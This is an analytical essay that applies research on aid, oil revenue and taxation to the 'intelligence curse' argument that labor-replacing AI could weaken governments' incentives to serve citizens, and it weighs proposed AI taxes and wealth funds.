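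The average score was about 4, so the estimates of harm probably depend on a small number of countries. The study also measures the ability to tax, not whether citizens can hold the government to account. Resource money can replace taxes even where institutions are strong. Masi and colleagues cite a study of US states in which each extra dollar of resource revenue was associated with 25 cents less in other revenue, close to the 28 cents the IMF team found for grants. But in a democracy, voters may have chosen to take part of the windfall as lower taxes.

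A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti gives more direct evidence on politics. It found that established democracies escaped the political harm of oil discoveries. Ross describes other studies in which oil stabilized rich democracies with strong institutions but weakened accountability elsewhere. Countries with strong institutions differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to say which of their features protects them.

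Institutions are also hard to build once the money has arrived. In the workshop paper *What Can We Learn About the Management of Natural Resources* (2009), Morrison argues that special funds for resource revenue seem to have worked only where governments already managed their budgets well. He suggests that leaving the oil in the ground may be best for very badly governed countries.

### How rulers respond

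Citizens can make demands without getting anything for them. Weigel did not study how the government in Kananga responded, partly because it plans roads and other services for areas much larger than a neighborhood. Congo had also canceled its elections in 2016 and 2017, so residents could complain about their leaders but had no regular way to remove them. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on more than 500 members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda, but it examined their beliefs about taxes, oil and aid rather than what they did with the money.

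A ruler may also anticipate these demands and avoid them. Weigel suggests that governments might choose tariffs and sales taxes because people notice them less than property and income taxes. Such a government could collect plenty of revenue and still face few demands from the public. If he is right, total tax revenue is a poor guide to accountability, and the visibility of taxes matters more.

*Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them revenue from natural resources. The districts that received this revenue spent more and did not lower local taxes. But Indonesian districts have little power to tax, so they had few taxes to cut.

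Weigel cites three studies from Latin America that bear more directly on accountability. They found that local governments were less corrupt and spent more on public goods when taxes made up more of their revenue. This is the best support here for the claim that rulers, and not only citizens, behave differently when taxes fund the government. But voters in these places elect their mayors, so the findings may not apply to rulers who cannot be voted out.

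## The intelligence curse argument and the replies to it

Aid and oil change where a government gets its money, but most people in aid-dependent and oil-rich countries still work for a living. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine governments that no longer need their people's work. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power, by voting or revolting. AI would remove the financial reason and, they fear, weaken people's ability to threaten those in power.

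### From lost jobs to lost bargaining power

The argument has four steps:

1. AI replaces labor. Companies stop hiring junior office staff, then automate more senior jobs, and robots eventually take over manual work.
2. Government revenue shifts. As wages shrink, so do the taxes on them, and governments turn to the profits of companies that make or use AI.
3. Schools and welfare stop paying for themselves. Today a government that trains an engineer gets decades of tax in return. If AI does the engineering, it gets nothing back. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government has no financial reason to hire them.
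4. People lose bargaining power. They can't strike or take their skills elsewhere, and the government can manage without their taxes.

Drago and Laine write that taxes will still matter to governments, "but only those from corporations". A government would then rely on taxing companies and would not need to tax people's work. Beblawi's Gulf states, by contrast, hardly had to tax anyone.

The word "only" probably goes too far. Value-added tax provides just over a fifth of tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to its *Revenue Statistics 2025*. People without wages would still pay it whenever they bought something. But if they lived on government payments, the government would merely be getting some of its own money back.

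Drago and Laine also think that a government that kept investing in its people anyway would lose out to its rivals. They take this idea from a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues, who argue that rivalry forces states to adopt whatever form of society competes best. For example, bronze weapons were scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. If AI made armies and economies strong without many people, states that spent heavily on people might fall behind. This part of the argument doesn't depend on taxes, so evidence about aid can't support or weaken it.

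### How to tell whether it is happening

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia than like the OECD average.

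That has not happened yet. Corporate tax supplies an average of 11.8 percent of tax revenue in OECD countries, according to the Tax Foundation's *OECD Tax Revenue by Country 2024* (2024). The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) gives the latest worldwide figure, an average of 17.3 percent across 135 countries and territories in 2023. Social security contributions and personal income tax, which both fall mainly on people's earnings, together still supplied 49 percent of tax revenue in OECD countries that year.

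The corporate share is only a rough indicator, though. According to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*, it is high in some regions mostly because governments there collect little from other taxes. A carmaker with 50,000 workers also pays corporate tax, and the government that collects it has good reason to want those workers healthy and skilled. A fall in taxes on earnings would be a more direct sign. In a podcast interview, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago named other signs, including rising inequality, falling social mobility and unemployment among the youngest workers.

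### Evidence from oil, guano and nitrates

None of the series' seven chapters cites a study of aid and taxation. The early chapters, on jobs and capital, draw on wage forecasts and the history of inequality. The chapter that defines the curse relies on research on natural resources, including 1997 works by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl and the sociologist Miguel Centeno.

In an online exchange about the essays, a reader doubted the usual account of the resource curse. Drago replied by quoting a passage in which Karl lists foreign aid, along with oil, farming, remittances and borrowing, among the sources of revenue that shape a state's institutions. So the theory behind the intelligence curse does cover aid, although the quoted passage contains no test of the claim.

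Drago also quoted Centeno on Peru, which in the 19th century earned large sums from guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer. The government abolished a long-standing tax in 1855, put off modernizing the rest of its tax system and borrowed heavily. This is a clear case of outside money replacing a tax. But Centeno calls the abolished tax regressive, meaning it fell most heavily on the poor, so ordinary Peruvians probably welcomed the change.

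The series' most detailed evidence comes from a 2023 study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s. Each then had a single autocrat for decades and received a little over $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

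Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to build a welfare state. Their comparison partly supports Drago and Laine, because Eibl and Hertog agree that oil-rich rulers have little economic reason to provide welfare and will neglect their people if nothing else stops them. It also shows that governments with similar rents can treat their people very differently.

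Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can later go back to repression. They also expect AI to make revolts much harder, since it could spot plots early and control armed drones. That is plausible, but it concerns surveillance and force, so it would apply even to a government that still relied on income tax.

### How AI revenue differs from aid

Suppose AI revenue worked like grants. A government collects 15 percent of GDP in ordinary taxes and then begins to receive another 10 percent from AI companies. If it lost 28 or 10 cents of tax revenue per dollar received, as the IMF team estimated for grants, its ordinary taxes would fall by 2.8 or 1 percentage points of GDP.

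| Other taxes lost per dollar of AI revenue | Other taxes (% of GDP) | AI revenue (% of GDP) | Share of revenue from other taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 10 cents | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 28 cents | 12.2 | 10 | 55% |

The choice of estimate makes little difference to the last column. Even with no crowding out, ordinary taxes fall from 100 percent of government revenue to 60 percent because the new money is so large. If accountability depends on how much a government needs its citizens' taxes, most of the damage happens even when tax collection doesn't change.

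These figures are only an illustration. The disputed IMF estimates come from countries where grants averaged 4 percent of GDP, and nobody knows whether the same rate would hold at 10 percent. The example also leaves out Drago and Laine's main prediction, that wages will collapse.

Studies of aid try to hold the tax base constant, but with labor-replacing AI the base itself would shrink. Say the 15 percent of GDP comes entirely from a 25 percent tax on wages, and wages make up 60 percent of GDP. If wages then fall to 20 percent of GDP, the same tax raises only 5 percent. The government has lost 10 points of revenue, more than three times the loss on the higher IMF estimate, although its tax effort hasn't changed. (If AI also made the economy much larger, those 5 points could still be worth more money than the old 15.)

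Higher tax rates could make up for only part of the loss. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *e* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *e* is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, but under 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent. In the second case, even a finance ministry that cared deeply about taxing work would have little work to tax.

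AI revenue also differs from aid in who provides it. Foreign donors often pay for schools and clinics and may insist on them. An AI company has less reason to care about schools or clinics, and the government has to make it pay taxes. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can move ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries, which an oil company can't do with a well.

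In Bates and Lien's model of the tax bargain, AI companies would be like the merchant who gains influence because he can ship his goods elsewhere. A government that depended on their taxes might be accountable to a handful of companies rather than to its citizens. Neither aid nor oil produces quite this situation, and it could be worse for citizens than either.

Many governments might get little AI revenue. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country that imports its AI, such as Britain using American systems. The profit goes to the foreign owner as a licence fee, and ordinary corporate taxes capture little of it. Such a country would lose wage taxes without gaining the AI rents that are supposed to make its government independent of its citizens. Its leaders would have little money for welfare even if they wanted to provide it.

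### Would AI produce rents at all?

One reader objected that AI is not much like oil. Oil in the ground keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, but an AI company's rivals are always building something better or cheaper. The company has to keep spending to stay ahead, so it can't just collect rent. The reader thought this might be even worse for ordinary people, because all resources would go into competing.

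Drago and Laine also think the problem would be worse with AI than with oil because AI wouldn't run out. Saudi Arabia's oil could, which gives the country a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. Their point about how long the revenue could last is fair, but it doesn't show that competition would leave much profit to tax.

Wossnig cites an estimate that the price of AI per token, the small unit of text companies bill by, has been falling by a factor of roughly 200 a year. His model nonetheless assumes that AI rents equal about an eighth of the economy's output. He thinks they could reach a quarter, or even approach half, if a few companies gain more power over prices. Drago and Laine themselves want cheap, openly available models to keep prices down. If competition kept prices down, the gains would go to AI's users, and governments would have fewer concentrated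 profits to rely on for revenue.

### Is the resource curse real, and how did Norway escape it?

The reader who doubted the resource curse also objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove much. Drago replied by citing Karl and Centeno. Their work describes how resource money can weaken a state, but it can't show what would have happened without that money. The studies that Ross reviews are a better answer, at least for dictatorships.

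Some versions of the resource curse are weaker than the political one. Frankel argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (2026) that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Drago and Laine's argument does not depend on that idea, because it is about governments' incentives.

"The Intelligence Curse" discusses Norway more than any other exception. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people live well. The paper attributes this to good government and cites Masi and Ricciuti's finding that established democracies escaped the political harm of oil discoveries. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption when it found oil. The paper says that few countries can match that, and that freedom has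 been declining worldwide for 19 years.

But several of the countries that will earn large AI revenues are old democracies with working tax offices and courts. Karl made an exception for countries that had built up their states before the resource money arrived. Another reader noted that the failed oil states were mostly poor to begin with. Governments find it harder to close schools that voters' children already attend than to avoid building them in the first place.

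Norway is still not a full test of the argument. Drago and Laine's figures show that about 70 percent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil. Its government has also always needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it doesn't need its citizens for any of these. Drago and Laine describe their best case as a richer and more unequal Norway, and even there they expect people born without capital to have little chance of changing the world around them.

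### Can voters keep power without paying taxes?

The interviewer Gus Docker pointed out to Drago that democracies protect pensioners even though they produce little, and asked why governments couldn't protect everyone in the same way. Drago answered that pensioners have usually worked and paid into the system for about 40 years. He added that the United States treated old people much worse before the New Deal of the 1930s, which workers helped to win through mass unrest. He fears a world in which "we all are pensioners forever" and depend on the result of the next election.

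This answer explains how pensioners won their protection better than it explains why they keep it. Retired people can't strike, but governments still hesitate to cut their pensions, largely because retired people vote. Many countries also support people too disabled ever to have worked. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda suggest that citizens don't need to pay taxes before they demand accountability.

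Drago and Laine accept that a stable democracy can override economic incentives, but they doubt that democracy would stay stable once most people had no economic power. Drago supports this with English history, in which lords with their own property forced concessions from the king. Boucoyannis disputes that kind of history. Even if it is right, it concerns how people win rights, which is a different question from how they keep them.

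Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), a few months before Drago and Laine published their series. They argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented, and they too point to rentier states. But they think governments depend on people for more than taxes. Governments also need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and officials and judges, who use their own judgment in applying the law.

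Elections are a weaker reply to this version of the argument. Even the richest oil states have needed soldiers and civil servants. If AI replaced them, citizens could keep voting while the government lost its practical reasons to respect the result. This argument could still hold even if grants and oil had no effect on taxes. It is also more speculative, because no state has automated its army and civil service.

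### Would taxing AI help?

American politicians and executives proposed several AI taxes in 2026. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, and Wossnig describe them:

- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies that would start a public wealth fund.
- Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a tax on tokens to pay for a workforce fund.
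- Gabriel Weinberg, of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, set aside for displaced workers.
- Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of AI models.
- Virginia lawmakers went further and approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

Irwin and colleagues use the rentier-state argument, carelessly in places, to support a token tax. They write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. They also urge governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. But on Drago and Laine's account, governments would be eager to tax AI because it would be their main source of income. They would lose the incentive to spend the money on their people, so rules about spending are more urgent than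 the tax itself.

Any successful AI tax would make the government more dependent on AI revenue, which would be a sign of the curse by Drago and Laine's indicator. But if wages collapsed, having no such tax would be worse, because the government could pay for very little. Who controls the money would determine how much the dependence matters. If the tax goes into the general budget, ministers can spend it on data centers or the police. A fund that must pay citizens directly gives them an income, though a later government could change the rules. A government that owns shares in AI companies profits when they do, so it may hesitate to regulate them.

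Drago and Laine propose a wealth fund of this kind, with a fixed percentage going to citizens, and suggest writing a duty to meet basic needs into constitutions. But they do not trust institutions alone, because the curse would give leaders a reason to undermine them. They also want to prevent AI disasters without concentrating control of the technology, spread AI widely, and strengthen democracy through measures such as faster courts and campaign finance reform. In the short term, they would favor AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them.

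In the longer term, Drago and Laine hope that each person will have AI agents that earn money for them. The state would tax the person's income, not the agents' activity. If the agents relied on their owners' judgment, as they also hope, the government would still have a reason to educate people. If the agents didn't, schooling would bring in no extra tax, but people might keep some bargaining power as owners. Unlike the residents of Kananga, though, the owners couldn't refuse to pay if the government took the tax from the company running the agents before the money reached the owners.
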